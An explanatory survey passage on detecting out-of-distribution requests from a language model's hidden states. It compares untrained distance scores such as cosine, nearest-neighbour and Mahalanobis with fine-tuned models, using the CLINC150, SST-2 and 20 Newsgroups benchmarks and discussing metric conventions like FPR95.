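# Detecting unfamiliar text from a language model's hidden states: untrained scores and small trained heads

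## What counts as unfamiliar text, and how is a detector judged?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning system comes from the same source as the data its makers had in mind. For text, the usual setting is a service built on a large language model, such as a bank's website assistant that is meant to handle transfers but also gets questions on other subjects. The model will answer nearly any of them fluently, so a fluent answer doesn't show that the bank meant to support the request. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for a shop's assistant that deals with orders and returns and receives a request for medical advice. The system should reject or reroute that request before it uses computation to generate an answer.

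A detector can use a language model's hidden states, the vectors inside the network, which take almost no extra computation to obtain because the model produces them anyway. It is still unclear whether these vectors are enough on their own or whether a service needs to train a small detector on them.

### From a text to a single vector

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("positive" may split into "posi" and "tive"). It turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, typically a few thousand, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the work of layer $\ell$ at one token position as a sum:

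$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The attention term brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward term processes each position separately. The result, $h_\ell$, is the token's hidden state at that layer. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

A text of $T$ tokens in a model of $L$ layers therefore has $T \times L$ hidden states, and most detectors need one vector. Suppose the layer is fixed. Two ways of getting from $T$ vectors to one are standard. The first is to keep the last token's vector and drop the rest. In a causal model, where each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, the last token is the only one that has seen the whole input, as *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) points out. The second is to take the mean over tokens,

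$$\bar{z} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t,$$

which in a causal model mixes in many vectors that reflect only the opening of the text. (Older encoder models such as RoBERTa read in both directions, and there researchers often take the vector of a special token at the start.)

Averaging the token vectors and using only the last one both lose information. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, built a toy case in which the mean fails completely. Each text has two tokens. In familiar texts, one is near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1), while in unfamiliar texts, one is near (−1, 1) and the other near (1, −1). The two kinds of text have well-separated tokens, but both average to roughly (0, 0). Using the last token forces everything about the text through one position. In *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025), the performance of last-token vectors on a sentence-similarity task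 drops sharply as inputs get longer.

How much the choice matters in practice is less clear, because most studies use only one rule. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 rules on three causal models, using linear classifiers for 17 concepts such as hedging or an academic tone. Given one passage with the concept and one without, the last-token classifier scored the passage with the concept higher 76.4% of the time on average. The best rule, which pools over windows of tokens, averaged 78.0%, though its lead was 4 to 11 points on concepts of medium difficulty. These results apply only loosely to detecting unfamiliar text, which is a different task from recognising a concept.

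### Unfamiliar compared with what?

The pretraining data of any large language model surely includes many medical questions, so a medical question is not unfamiliar text. Outsiders cannot inspect this data for most models, and it is so broad that hardly any ordinary text would fall outside it. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, remark that web-scale training has blurred the older boundary between what a model had seen in training and what it had not.

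Researchers therefore pick a reference set, a sample of the text that a given service should handle, and call an input in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) states that ID refers to the downstream dataset and not to the pretraining data, and *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) uses OOD in the same way. The same sentence can therefore be ID for a clinic's assistant and OOD for a bank's, even if both run on the same model.

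OOD inputs also differ in how far they are from the reference set. Suppose the bank's assistant supports only transfers. A question about the right dose of a painkiller is far-OOD, meaning that it comes from another domain or task. "What is in my account?" is near-OOD, meaning that it is still about banking but belongs to a class that the reference set lacks. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) use almost the same contrast between transfers and balances in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, and note that near-OOD inputs are typically harder to recognise.

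Studies use these labels differently, though. Li and colleagues call banking requests "near-domain" when the reference set consists of travel requests, while Liu and colleagues reserve near-OOD for new classes inside one domain. Liu and colleagues also leave IMDB film reviews out of the OOD data when the reference set is SST-2, since both datasets concern sentiment. Uppaal and colleagues use the same pair in one of their OOD tests, with IMDB as the reference set and SST-2 as the OOD data. The two datasets a study compared are therefore a safer guide than the label it gave them.

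*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) draws a second distinction, which overlaps with the first. It divides a text's features into semantic features, which help to predict its label, and background features, which are statistically independent of the label. For a classifier trained on film reviews, book reviews are a background shift, because "beautifully" still signals praise but "book" has replaced "movie". A request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system is a semantic shift, because no existing class fits it.

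The kind of shift can determine which detector works better. Arora and colleagues compared a language model's perplexity (how badly it predicts the tokens of the text) with a classifier's confidence. Neither score is based on hidden states. With film reviews as ID and Yelp reviews of businesses as OOD, perplexity ranked 98.7% of ID/OOD pairs correctly and confidence only 57.5%. With five news categories as ID and the remaining ones as OOD, confidence ranked 78.9% correctly and perplexity 60.2%. The sentiment classifier trained on film reviews was slightly more accurate on the Yelp reviews (94.4%) than on film reviews (93.8%), so flagging the Yelp reviews would have correctly identified the shift without being useful to the service.

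Li and colleagues encountered the same ambiguity when they had a language model paraphrase 500 banking requests without changing what the customer wanted. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from the mean of the reference set, was higher for the paraphrase than for the original request in nearly every pair. Whether that counts as a success depends on what the bank wants to detect. If it welcomes any request for a transfer, however phrased, the higher scores are false alarms.

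Arora and colleagues excluded shifts to a wholly different task, arguing that users usually know what a system is for. This was reasonable for single-purpose classifiers in 2021, but the argument seems weaker for chat assistants. A customer using a bank's assistant, for example, can't tell from an empty text box which tasks the bank intended it to handle.

### Four levels of training

In theory the best possible score is known. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, recall the standard result that no score separates two distributions better than the likelihood ratio

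$$s^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{OOD}}(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}.$$

Hofmann and colleagues start by defining a text as OOD if $p_{\text{ID}}(x)$ falls below some small threshold, which uses only the denominator of the ratio. This rule and the ratio rank inputs identically if OOD text is spread evenly over all possible inputs, but can disagree otherwise. A reference set gives information only about $p_{\text{ID}}$. Learning about $p_{\text{OOD}}$ requires examples of OOD text or a guess about what it will look like.

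Detectors thus differ in the data they use and in what they adjust, but papers often don't state these differences clearly. The table separates four levels.

| Level | Data needed to build the score | Weights that change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with no reference data | None | None | Perplexity under the pretrained model |
| Statistics of a reference set | Familiar text, sometimes with class labels | None | Mahalanobis distance in Uppaal and colleagues |
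| Detection head on a frozen model | Familiar text (one-class head), or familiar text plus OOD examples (supervised head) | Those of the head | Linear head in Li and colleagues |
| Fine-tuned model | Familiar text, usually with class labels | Those of the language model, or small matrices added inside it | Adapted LLaMA models in Liu and colleagues |

Uppaal and colleagues call their method "zero-shot" because it doesn't use data to update the model's parameters. It still needs a labelled reference set of ID text to estimate a covariance matrix and one mean per class. Liu and colleagues call a similar arrangement "zero-grad", which is more accurate because the method uses data but takes no gradient steps.

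"Lightweight" is a worse term because papers use it for different kinds of detector. Li and colleagues use it for a linear head trained on both ID and OOD examples, while Shaheen and Mendelson use it for scorers built from ID text alone. Their default scorer counts which internal features follow one another from layer to layer, so it is a statistic of the reference set and hardly a trained head. "Frozen" can also be ambiguous. Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged but trains small extra matrices inside each layer. This changes the hidden states, so the method belongs in the bottom row.

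Every score, including those in the top row, needs some familiar text to set a sensible threshold. Researchers may also have used labelled OOD examples to choose the layer for a score that looks untrained, or even to decide whether high or low values mean "unusual". Saghir counts a method as semi-supervised if labelled data was used for that second decision.

### AUROC and FPR95

A detector gives each input a score and compares it with a threshold to decide whether to flag the input. It can wrongly flag an ID input or miss an OOD one, and moving the threshold makes one mistake rarer and the other more common. Below are ten invented requests to the bank's transfer assistant, with invented scores. A higher score means a more unusual request.

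| Score | Request | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transfer 40 pounds to my savings | ID |
| 2 | Send the rent to my landlord | ID |
| 3 | Move 200 to the joint account | ID |
| 4 | Pay Anna back for lunch | ID |
| 5 | What is in my account? | near-OOD |
| 6 | Freeze my card | near-OOD |
| 7 | Can I get a mortgage on a houseboat? | near-OOD |
| 8 | Which museums in Lisbon open on Mondays? | far-OOD |
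| 9 | yo shift 2 hundred 2 me mum asap | ID |
| 10 | How much ibuprofen can a toddler take? | far-OOD |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with a tie counting as half. Five ID and five OOD requests make 25 pairs. The four ordinary transfers score below every OOD request, giving 20 correct pairs. The slangy transfer scores below only the ibuprofen question, adding one more, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the detector tends to score ID inputs higher than OOD inputs. Li and colleagues checked their set-up by scoring held-out SST-2 sentences against others from the same dataset. Every scorer they tried had an AUROC of 0.49 or 0.50, as expected.

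AUROC needs no threshold, which is convenient for researchers but a little misleading for anyone using a detector, who must choose one. In one test by Li and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.84, yet it caught none of the OOD texts at a threshold set to reject few familiar ones. The OOD texts scored above most of the familiar texts, but a tail of familiar texts scored higher still.

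FPR95 (the false-positive rate at 95%) measures error at a single threshold. The threshold is set so that the detector correctly classifies 95% of one class, and FPR95 is the error rate on the other class. But papers differ on which class they fix at 95%.

In the ten-request example, the same detector with the same scores has an FPR95 of either 80% or 20%, depending on the convention. With five inputs per class, reaching 95% requires all five. One convention accepts 95% of the ID text. The threshold must then be above the slangy transfer's score of 9, so the detector misses four of the five OOD requests and FPR95 is 80%. The other convention catches 95% of the OOD text. The detector must then flag every score of 5 or higher, which includes one of the five ID requests, so FPR95 is 20%.

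Some papers fix the rate at which a detector accepts in-distribution (ID) inputs, while others fix the rate at which it detects out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found image-recognition papers that cite one another but switch between these conventions without saying so. Papers on text also differ. Uppaal and colleagues and Liu and colleagues fix the acceptance of ID text, whereas Arora and colleagues fix the detection of OOD text. Both conventions were still in use in 2026, the first in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* and the second in *OOD-RL-Bench*.

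For the Mahalanobis distance on banking requests from the CLINC150 dataset, Liu and colleagues report 0.568 with LLaMA-7B, and Li and colleagues report 0.963 with LLaMA2-7B. The two numbers probably measure different errors, so the higher one may not mean that the method did much worse. Li and colleagues discuss theirs in terms of how many ID requests are rejected to reach a high OOD detection rate, which points to the other convention. AUROC avoids this problem because swapping the roles of the classes and reversing the score leaves it unchanged.

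Neither metric accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. If 10 of 1,000 requests are OOD and the bank accepts 95% of the ID ones, it turns away about 50 legitimate customers and correctly rejects at most 10 requests.

### The benchmarks

Four datasets recur in this literature. Researchers mostly use the first two for near-OOD tests, in which they hold out some of the classes, and the last two as reference sets for far-OOD tests.

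- CLINC150, from Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, has 22,500 short requests to an assistant, covering 150 intents in 10 domains, plus 1,200 requests that fit none of them.
- Banking77 has 13,083 customer queries to a bank in 77 closely related intents, according to *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024).
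- 20 Newsgroups is a collection of posts from 20 internet discussion groups, sorted by topic.
- SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews, each marked as positive or negative.

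## How can hidden states be scored without training a detector?

An untrained score compares the vector of a new text with the vectors of the reference set. Below, $z$ is the new text's vector, $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the reference vectors and $d$ is the number of dimensions. A higher score here means a more unusual text, although many papers negate the score so that familiar text scores high.

### Distances to individual reference texts

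Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors. A common form compares the new text with the reference text most similar to it:

$$s_{\cos}(z) = 1 - \max_i \frac{z^\top z_i}{\|z\|\,\|z_i\|}$$

The score is 0 if some reference vector points in the same direction as the vector being scored, and 1 if the closest reference vector is at a right angle to it. This assumes that a vector's direction separates familiar from unfamiliar text and that its length is irrelevant.

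One stray medical question in the bank's reference set would be enough to make other medical questions look familiar under this rule. The distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour is more robust. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, first scale every vector to length 1, giving $\hat z = z/\|z\|$. They then sort the reference vectors by distance from the new one and keep the $k$-th distance:

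$$s_{k\text{NN}}(z) = \|\hat z - \hat z_{(k)}\|$$

With $k = 10$, a text gets a low score only if ten reference texts lie close to it. The squared distance between two unit vectors is twice their cosine distance, so with $k = 1$ this score and the cosine score rank texts in the same order.

Neither score assumes that familiar texts form a cloud of any particular shape, but someone has to choose $k$. Sun and colleagues, who worked with images, chose 50 for one dataset and 200 for another. Values that large could be a problem for intent data. CLINC150 has about 100 training requests per intent, so with $k = 200$ an ordinary request's score would depend on its distance to a request with a different intent.

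### Mahalanobis distance

Euclidean distance weights all directions equally, but familiar texts usually vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Suppose hidden states had only two dimensions, and the bank's transfer requests averaged (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 4 in the first dimension and 0.5 in the second. The slangy transfer request ("yo shift 2 hundred 2 me mum asap") lies at (6, 0), and "Freeze my card", which the assistant doesn't support, lies at (1, 2).

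| Request | Position | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slangy transfer (ID) | (6, 0) | 6 | 6/4 = 1.5 |
| Freeze my card (OOD) | (1, 2) | √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2 | √((1/4)² + (2/0.5)²) ≈ 4.0 |

Euclidean distance wrongly ranks the transfer as more unusual than the card request. Mahalanobis distance first divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. The transfer is then 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, while the card request is four standard deviations away in a dimension where transfers barely differ.

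In real hidden states the dimensions are correlated, so dividing each coordinate separately isn't enough. The general formula uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the reference set:

$$s(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\left(u_i^\top (z-\mu)\right)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean, the $u_i$ are the principal directions of the reference set (the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$), and $\lambda_i$ is the variance along $u_i$. Papers generally leave the result squared, which doesn't change the ranking.

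The weighting can produce the wrong order when unfamiliar text differs from familiar text along a direction in which familiar text already varies widely. If an unsupported request is at (7, 0) and a transfer is at (0, 1), Euclidean distance now ranks them correctly, at 7 and 1. Mahalanobis distance reverses the order, giving 1.75 to the unsupported request and 2 to the transfer.

In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found this pattern in vectors of 77 numbers that summarise how a transformer's output shifts when some of its attention heads are switched off. In four settings with text, images or scanned documents, the top 10% of directions by variance held 86–94% of the difference between ID and OOD inputs. With SST-2 as the reference set and 20 Newsgroups as OOD, replacing Mahalanobis with Euclidean distance on these summaries raised the AUROC from 0.868 to 0.908. With MNLI,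 a dataset of sentence pairs, as OOD, the same change lowered it from 0.838 to 0.808. These summaries aren't hidden states, and Mahalanobis distance on the fine-tuned model's own vectors did better than either distance on the summaries (0.927 for 20 Newsgroups and 0.898 for MNLI). The difficulty is still general, because no one can tell from a reference set in which direction OOD text will differ from it.

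### One mean per class or one mean for everything

If the reference texts have class labels, the usual score is the distance to the nearest class mean $\mu_c$:

$$s_{\text{class}}(z) = \min_c\, (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_w^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

All classes share one covariance matrix, $\Sigma_w$, which measures the spread of texts around their own class mean. This assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud (a bell curve in many dimensions) and that all the clouds have the same shape.

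The label-free form, or marginal Mahalanobis distance, uses a single mean $\mu_0$ and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma_0$ for the whole reference set:

$$s_0(z) = (z-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (z-\mu_0)$$

The label-free score suits a service that has many past requests but no labels. However, it can miss unfamiliar text that falls between classes. Suppose that in one dimension two equally large classes centre on −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. A new text at 0 is five standard deviations from each class's mean, but it sits on the overall mean, so its label-free score is 0, the lowest possible. Near-OOD text may well fall into such gaps. A nearest-neighbour score would catch the text at 0, even without labels.

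A third version, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the label-free score from the class-based one. Ren and colleagues proposed it in 2021 for near-OOD inputs. The subtraction reduces the influence of directions in which a text is equally far from every class.

All three versions add up thousands of terms, which makes a shift along a single direction hard to detect. If the vectors are Gaussian and the estimates exact, each term of the label-free score averages 1 for a familiar text. The total averages $d$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$, or about 4,096 ± 91 for a model with 4,096 dimensions. If unfamiliar texts differ from familiar ones only by a shift along one direction, the shift must be about 12 standard deviations along that direction for their average score to reach the 95th percentile of familiar texts' scores. In two dimensions, a shift of 2 standard deviations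 would be enough.

### The residual outside the main components

Another option is to use only the low-variance directions. Let the columns of $U_m$ be the $m$ principal directions with the most variance. The residual score is the length of what remains after removing the part of the vector that lies along them:

$$s_{\text{res}}(z) = \left\| (I - U_m U_m^\top)(z - \mu_0) \right\|$$

*In or Out?* (2023) describes the method as assuming that meaningful features lie in a low-dimensional space, while OOD inputs also extend outside it. In the two-dimensional example with $m = 1$, the slangy transfer scores 0 and the card request scores 2, which is the right order. But the unsupported request at (7, 0) also scores 0, because it departs only along the main direction. Projecting onto the main components would keep the part that this score discards.

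The residual weights all the directions it uses equally, so it never divides by a tiny variance. It comes from *ViM* (2022), a method for image classifiers that measures the residual from an origin set by the classifier's weights, then combines it with the classifier's outputs. A language model without a classifier has no such origin, so the reference mean is the natural substitute.

The scores also differ in what a service must store. The table shows how many stored numbers each score needs for CLINC150's 15,000 training requests, which fall into 150 classes, using LLaMA-7B's 4,096-dimensional hidden states.

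| Score | What to store | Numbers stored | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, $k$-th neighbour | Every reference vector | 61 million | Familiar text has familiar text close by |
| Mahalanobis, class means | Class means, shared covariance | 17.4 million | Gaussian classes of the same shape |
| Mahalanobis, label-free | One mean, one covariance | 16.8 million | One Gaussian cloud |
| Residual, $m = 500$ | One mean, 500 directions | 2.1 million | Familiar text lies near a 500-dimensional subspace |

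Even the largest of these takes up about 250 megabytes, much less than a model with seven billion weights. Storage therefore rarely matters when choosing a score, unless the reference set grows to millions of texts.

### Estimating the covariance from too few texts

The number of reference texts matters much more. A covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries, but a new service may have only a few hundred example requests to estimate them from. The hidden states of $n$ texts can vary around their mean in at most $n-1$ directions. In every other direction the estimated variance is zero, so the Mahalanobis formula divides by zero. A common workaround, the pseudo-inverse, leaves those directions out. This is a poor fix because the reference texts all have the same value in each of those directions, so a departure there should count most.

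In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) separated this problem from the quality of the vectors. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, whose vectors have 768 dimensions, on five requests from each of the 12 classes of ROSTD, a dataset of requests to an assistant. With a covariance matrix estimated from those 60 requests, the AUROC was 0.850. When they estimated the covariance from about 30,000 requests using the same model, the AUROC rose to 0.989, which shows that the vectors had not been the main limitation. Most of the gain came with the first 400 requests, fewer than the number of dimensions.

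A service that has only 60 requests can use shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance matrix $S$ with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,S + \alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(S)}{d}\,I$$

The term $\operatorname{tr}(S)/d$ is the average variance. Shrinkage raises the small variances and lowers the large ones, so none remains zero. At $\alpha = 0$ the result is the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, and at $\alpha = 1$ it ranks texts exactly as Euclidean distance does. In the two-dimensional example, $\alpha = 0.1$ changes the variances from 16 and 0.25 to 15.2 and 1.04. The squared scores become 2.4 for the slangy transfer and 3.9 for the card request, so the order is still right. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the squared scores are 3.0 and 1.0, so the order is wrong, as it is with Euclidean distance.

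In Talur and colleagues' experiments, shrinkage with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.1 raised the five-shot AUROC on ROSTD from 0.851 to 0.944. On a version with only three classes, and so 15 requests, it raised AUROC from 0.714 to 0.949. It made no difference on CLINC150 with ten requests per class (1,500 in all). An even simpler method, which keeps each dimension's variance and sets all correlations to zero, did almost as well as shrinkage on ROSTD (0.939). This suggests that the 60 ROSTD texts contain little usable information about correlations among the 768 dimensions.

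The Ledoit–Wolf method calculates $\alpha$ from the data, choosing the value that minimises the expected squared error of the covariance matrix. It performed about as well as the fixed value in these tests. *CLASP* (2026), a detector for vision-language models, combines it with the label-free score and adds a small constant to every variance for numerical stability. But an accurate covariance matrix doesn't guarantee good detection. Balachandran's 0.868 came from a detector that used Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, and Euclidean distance on the same vectors did better.

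### Vectors crowded in a narrow cone

Cosine distance doesn't require estimating a covariance matrix, but it works less well in models where the vectors of all texts point in roughly the same direction. This property is called anisotropy, and its opposite, an even spread over all directions, is isotropy.

When hidden states lie in a narrow cone, changes in the component they share can affect cosine distance more than differences in content do. For example, if every vector has a large first coordinate, shared by all texts, and a small second one that reflects content, then (10, 1) and (10, −1) have opposite content but a cosine similarity of 0.98. This high similarity doesn't by itself lower AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, but variation in the shared coordinate can change that order. If (10, 1) is the only reference text, a familiar text at (4, 1) has the same content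 and a similarity of 0.989. An unfamiliar text at (10, 0) has none of that content but a similarity of 0.995, so cosine distance wrongly ranks the familiar text as the less familiar of the two.

Mahalanobis distance is less affected by this crowding. It subtracts the mean, which removes the shared component, and then divides any remaining variation in that component by a large variance. Liu and colleagues argue that the crowding occurs in BERT-family models but not in LLaMA models, which would explain why cosine distance works well on LLaMA models. *Trust The Typical* (2026) likewise describes the embeddings of large language models as evenly spread.

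### When does Mahalanobis distance work?

Lee and colleagues introduced the class-based score for neural networks in 2018. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) reported that it worked well on transformers fine-tuned to classify requests. With a fine-tuned RoBERTa on CLINC150, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.984, against 0.971 for the classifier's confidence. Euclidean distance did far worse. The label-free form performed almost as well as the one with class means, and its performance fell less when there was less training data.

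Podolskiy and colleagues explain this by how fine-tuning arranges the vectors. After fine-tuning, the 150 class means of CLINC150 were nearly at right angles to one another and almost equal in length, and each class was packed tightly around its mean. Familiar requests therefore lay close to a subspace of about 150 dimensions, and OOD requests stood out in the remaining low-variance directions. They did not see this pattern in RoBERTa before fine-tuning. Uppaal and colleagues later applied the same formula to a frozen RoBERTa, so any success it has there needs a different explanation.

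Even after fine-tuning, the score had trouble with requests close in meaning to a supported one. For example, CLINC150 has an intent for sending text messages, and the detector wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message". A good classifier also didn't guarantee distances that were useful for detection. On SNIPS, another set of requests, a convolutional network reached an AUROC of 0.937 when scored by its confidence, but 0.871 when scored by Mahalanobis distance.

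More recent studies of when Mahalanobis distance succeeds have used image models, and two of them test its assumptions directly. Sun and colleagues found that their image classifier's features failed a statistical test for a Gaussian distribution. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, their nearest-neighbour score wrongly accepted 29% of OOD images on average, against 38% for Mahalanobis distance. However, Mahalanobis distance was better on three of the five OOD datasets and did worse by 49 and 36 percentage points on the other two.

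Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced many failures of the Mahalanobis score to the length of the vectors. In high dimensions, vectors from one Gaussian distribution should have nearly the same length. In a Swin transformer whose Mahalanobis scores worked badly, lengths varied widely both within and between classes. Short vectors got low scores whether or not the image was familiar, so the detector accepted many OOD images with short vectors. It often missed plain black or single-colour images for this reason.

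Their remedy is to scale every vector to length 1 before computing the means and the covariance. Across 44 image models, this lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% (again accepting 95% of ID images). It didn't help three models, two of which were vision transformers trained with the same recipe. The vector lengths in those two already roughly fit the Gaussian assumption.

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) report in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* that scaling vectors to length 1 is not always best. They replace each vector $z$ with $z/\|z\|^\beta$, where $\beta = 0$ leaves the vector unchanged and $\beta = 1$ gives it unit length. The best $\beta$ differed between image models and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length.

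To explain why some models suit the score, they measured two properties of the familiar data. The first is the local intrinsic dimension $m$, roughly the number of directions in which the data spread out around a typical point. They estimate it from the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ to a point's 50 nearest neighbours and average over points:

$$m(z) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

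When there are more directions, the neighbours lie closer to the outermost distance $r_k$, and the estimate is larger. The second property is the slope $s$ of the logarithm of the within-class variances, ordered from largest to smallest. When the slope is steep, the weights $1/\lambda_i$ differ greatly, so a vector's score depends heavily on the direction of its deviation. Across models, a lower product $m|s|$ was associated with better detection.

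Janiak and colleagues use this product, $m|s|$, to choose $\beta$ without OOD data. Over 12 image models, the average FPR95 was 37.2% for unchanged vectors, 36.0% at unit length and 35.3% with the chosen $\beta$, which is a small gain. Lower values of $m|s|$ were better when comparing models, but the rule selects a turning point of $m|s|$ as $\beta$ varies, which is a maximum for some models and a minimum for others.

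Neither this study nor Müller and Hein's included a language model, so the percentages are weak evidence about text. However, a service can easily repeat Müller and Hein's diagnosis without any OOD examples by plotting the length of each held-out familiar text's hidden state against its Mahalanobis score. If the two rise together, scaling the hidden states to unit length is worth trying.

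## How well do untrained scores work, and does fine-tuning the model improve them?

Until about 2023, researchers usually fine-tuned a language model on the reference set before measuring distances, as Podolskiy and colleagues did with RoBERTa. Fine-tuning requires labelled data, and a service then has to maintain a separate model for each task. The claim that frozen models are good enough comes largely from two studies.

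In the first study, Uppaal and colleagues compared a frozen RoBERTa-base model of about 125 million parameters with copies fine-tuned for ten epochs (passes through the training data), using three training objectives. Cross-entropy trains the model to predict each text's class. Task-adaptive pretraining first continues the original pretraining on the reference texts, then switches to cross-entropy. Supervised contrastive learning adds a term that pulls texts of the same class together and pushes other classes away. In the second study, Liu and colleagues tested frozen LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and fine-tuned the smallest. In both studies, FPR95 is the share of OOD texts that the detector wrongly accepts.

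### Text from another domain

Uppaal and colleagues used 20 Newsgroups as the reference set and seven other datasets as OOD text. On RTE, which contains sentence pairs from news and Wikipedia, Mahalanobis distance on the frozen model had an FPR95 of 0%, compared with 24.8% for the best fine-tuned model. On the other six datasets, the frozen model had 0% on five and 1.2% on IMDB film reviews, while the best of the three fine-tuning objectives had between 8.7% and 21.9%. The nearest-neighbour score on the frozen model did about as well as Mahalanobis distance. Results were almost the same whether a text's vector came from the special token at the start or from the mean over tokens.

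Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in much larger models. With SST-2 as the reference set, the Mahalanobis AUROC was between 0.991 and 0.994 at all four model sizes, and with 20 Newsgroups it was between 0.995 and 1.000. Cosine distance was equally good. A bigger model brings no visible benefit on these pairs because the smallest one already separates them almost perfectly. Lower numerical precision can matter more than model size. With SST-2 as the reference set, storing LLaMA-7B's weights as 8-bit integers reduced its AUROC from 0.991 to 0.955, though 16-bit weights barely lowered it.

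These results hold for distances between hidden states, but not for scores based on a frozen model's outputs. Liu and colleagues also scored each text by the probability that LLaMA-7B gave to the most likely class name. With the frozen model, the AUROC was 0.905 for SST-2 but only 0.441 for 20 Newsgroups, which is worse than chance. A frozen model hasn't been trained to answer a newsgroup post with the name of its topic, so these probabilities mean little before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the same score reached an AUROC of 0.947 for SST-2 and 0.959 for 20 Newsgroups.

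### One cluster per domain or one per class

Uppaal and colleagues attribute the decline in far-OOD detection after fine-tuning to a change in how the vectors cluster. In the pretrained model, all the newsgroup posts form one cluster and the RTE sentences form another, so distance from the newsgroup cluster easily separates the two. Fine-tuning splits the newsgroup cluster into 20, one for each class. The fine-tuned model then moves an RTE sentence's vector towards the topics it most resembles, but not fully into any of them, so the vector lands in the space between those classes.

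In the frozen model, the class means of 20 Newsgroups were on average 1.5 degrees apart, while a typical post was 4.3 degrees from its own class mean, so the classes overlapped almost completely. After one epoch of fine-tuning with cross-entropy, the class means were about 90 degrees apart, and a typical post was about 20 degrees from its own class mean.

This clearly shows that fine-tuning creates class clusters, but it is weaker evidence that the clusters cause the errors. Uppaal and colleagues also measured how much farther RTE sentences were from the nearest class mean than newsgroup posts were. Between the first and tenth epochs of cross-entropy training, this gap grew from 26.6 to 29.7 degrees and the classes became tighter, but Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 0.961 to 0.945. Detection can get worse while the average gap grows if a minority of RTE sentences land inside a class cluster.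 That is probably what happened, but it can't be confirmed from the averages.

Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping the training early. This helps, although most of the damage on RTE came in the first epoch:

| Reference set and OOD data | FPR95, frozen | FPR95, 1 epoch | FPR95, 10 epochs | Classification accuracy, 1 → 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, RTE | 0% | 22.1% | 28.5% | 79.1% → 85.8% |
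| IMDB, SST-2 | 0.4% | 25.4% | 61.8% | 93.8% → 93.9% |

The model here is RoBERTa, fine-tuned with cross-entropy loss and scored by Mahalanobis distance. For the newsgroups, the later epochs at least improved the classifier. For the film reviews, nine extra epochs raised the classifier's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points but more than doubled the share of OOD texts that the detector accepted.

A service that needs both a classifier and a detector could instead leave the model frozen and train only a linear classifier on top. Uppaal and colleagues tried this on 20 Newsgroups, and their best version reached 61% accuracy after 100 epochs, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning. That is poor for a classifier, but random guessing would get about 5%, so the frozen model's vectors contain a good deal of information about class.

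### The same task from another source

IMDB and SST-2 share the same two labels, so the difference between them is a background shift. A frozen model seems to do very well on it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, tested whether this holds more widely. They compared frozen and fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa-base on four background shifts and on four datasets with some classes held out. (Uppaal and colleagues describe their own work as the first to use distances on a frozen language model, but Chen and colleagues had already done so, and they credit the method to a 2021 paper by Xu and colleagues.)

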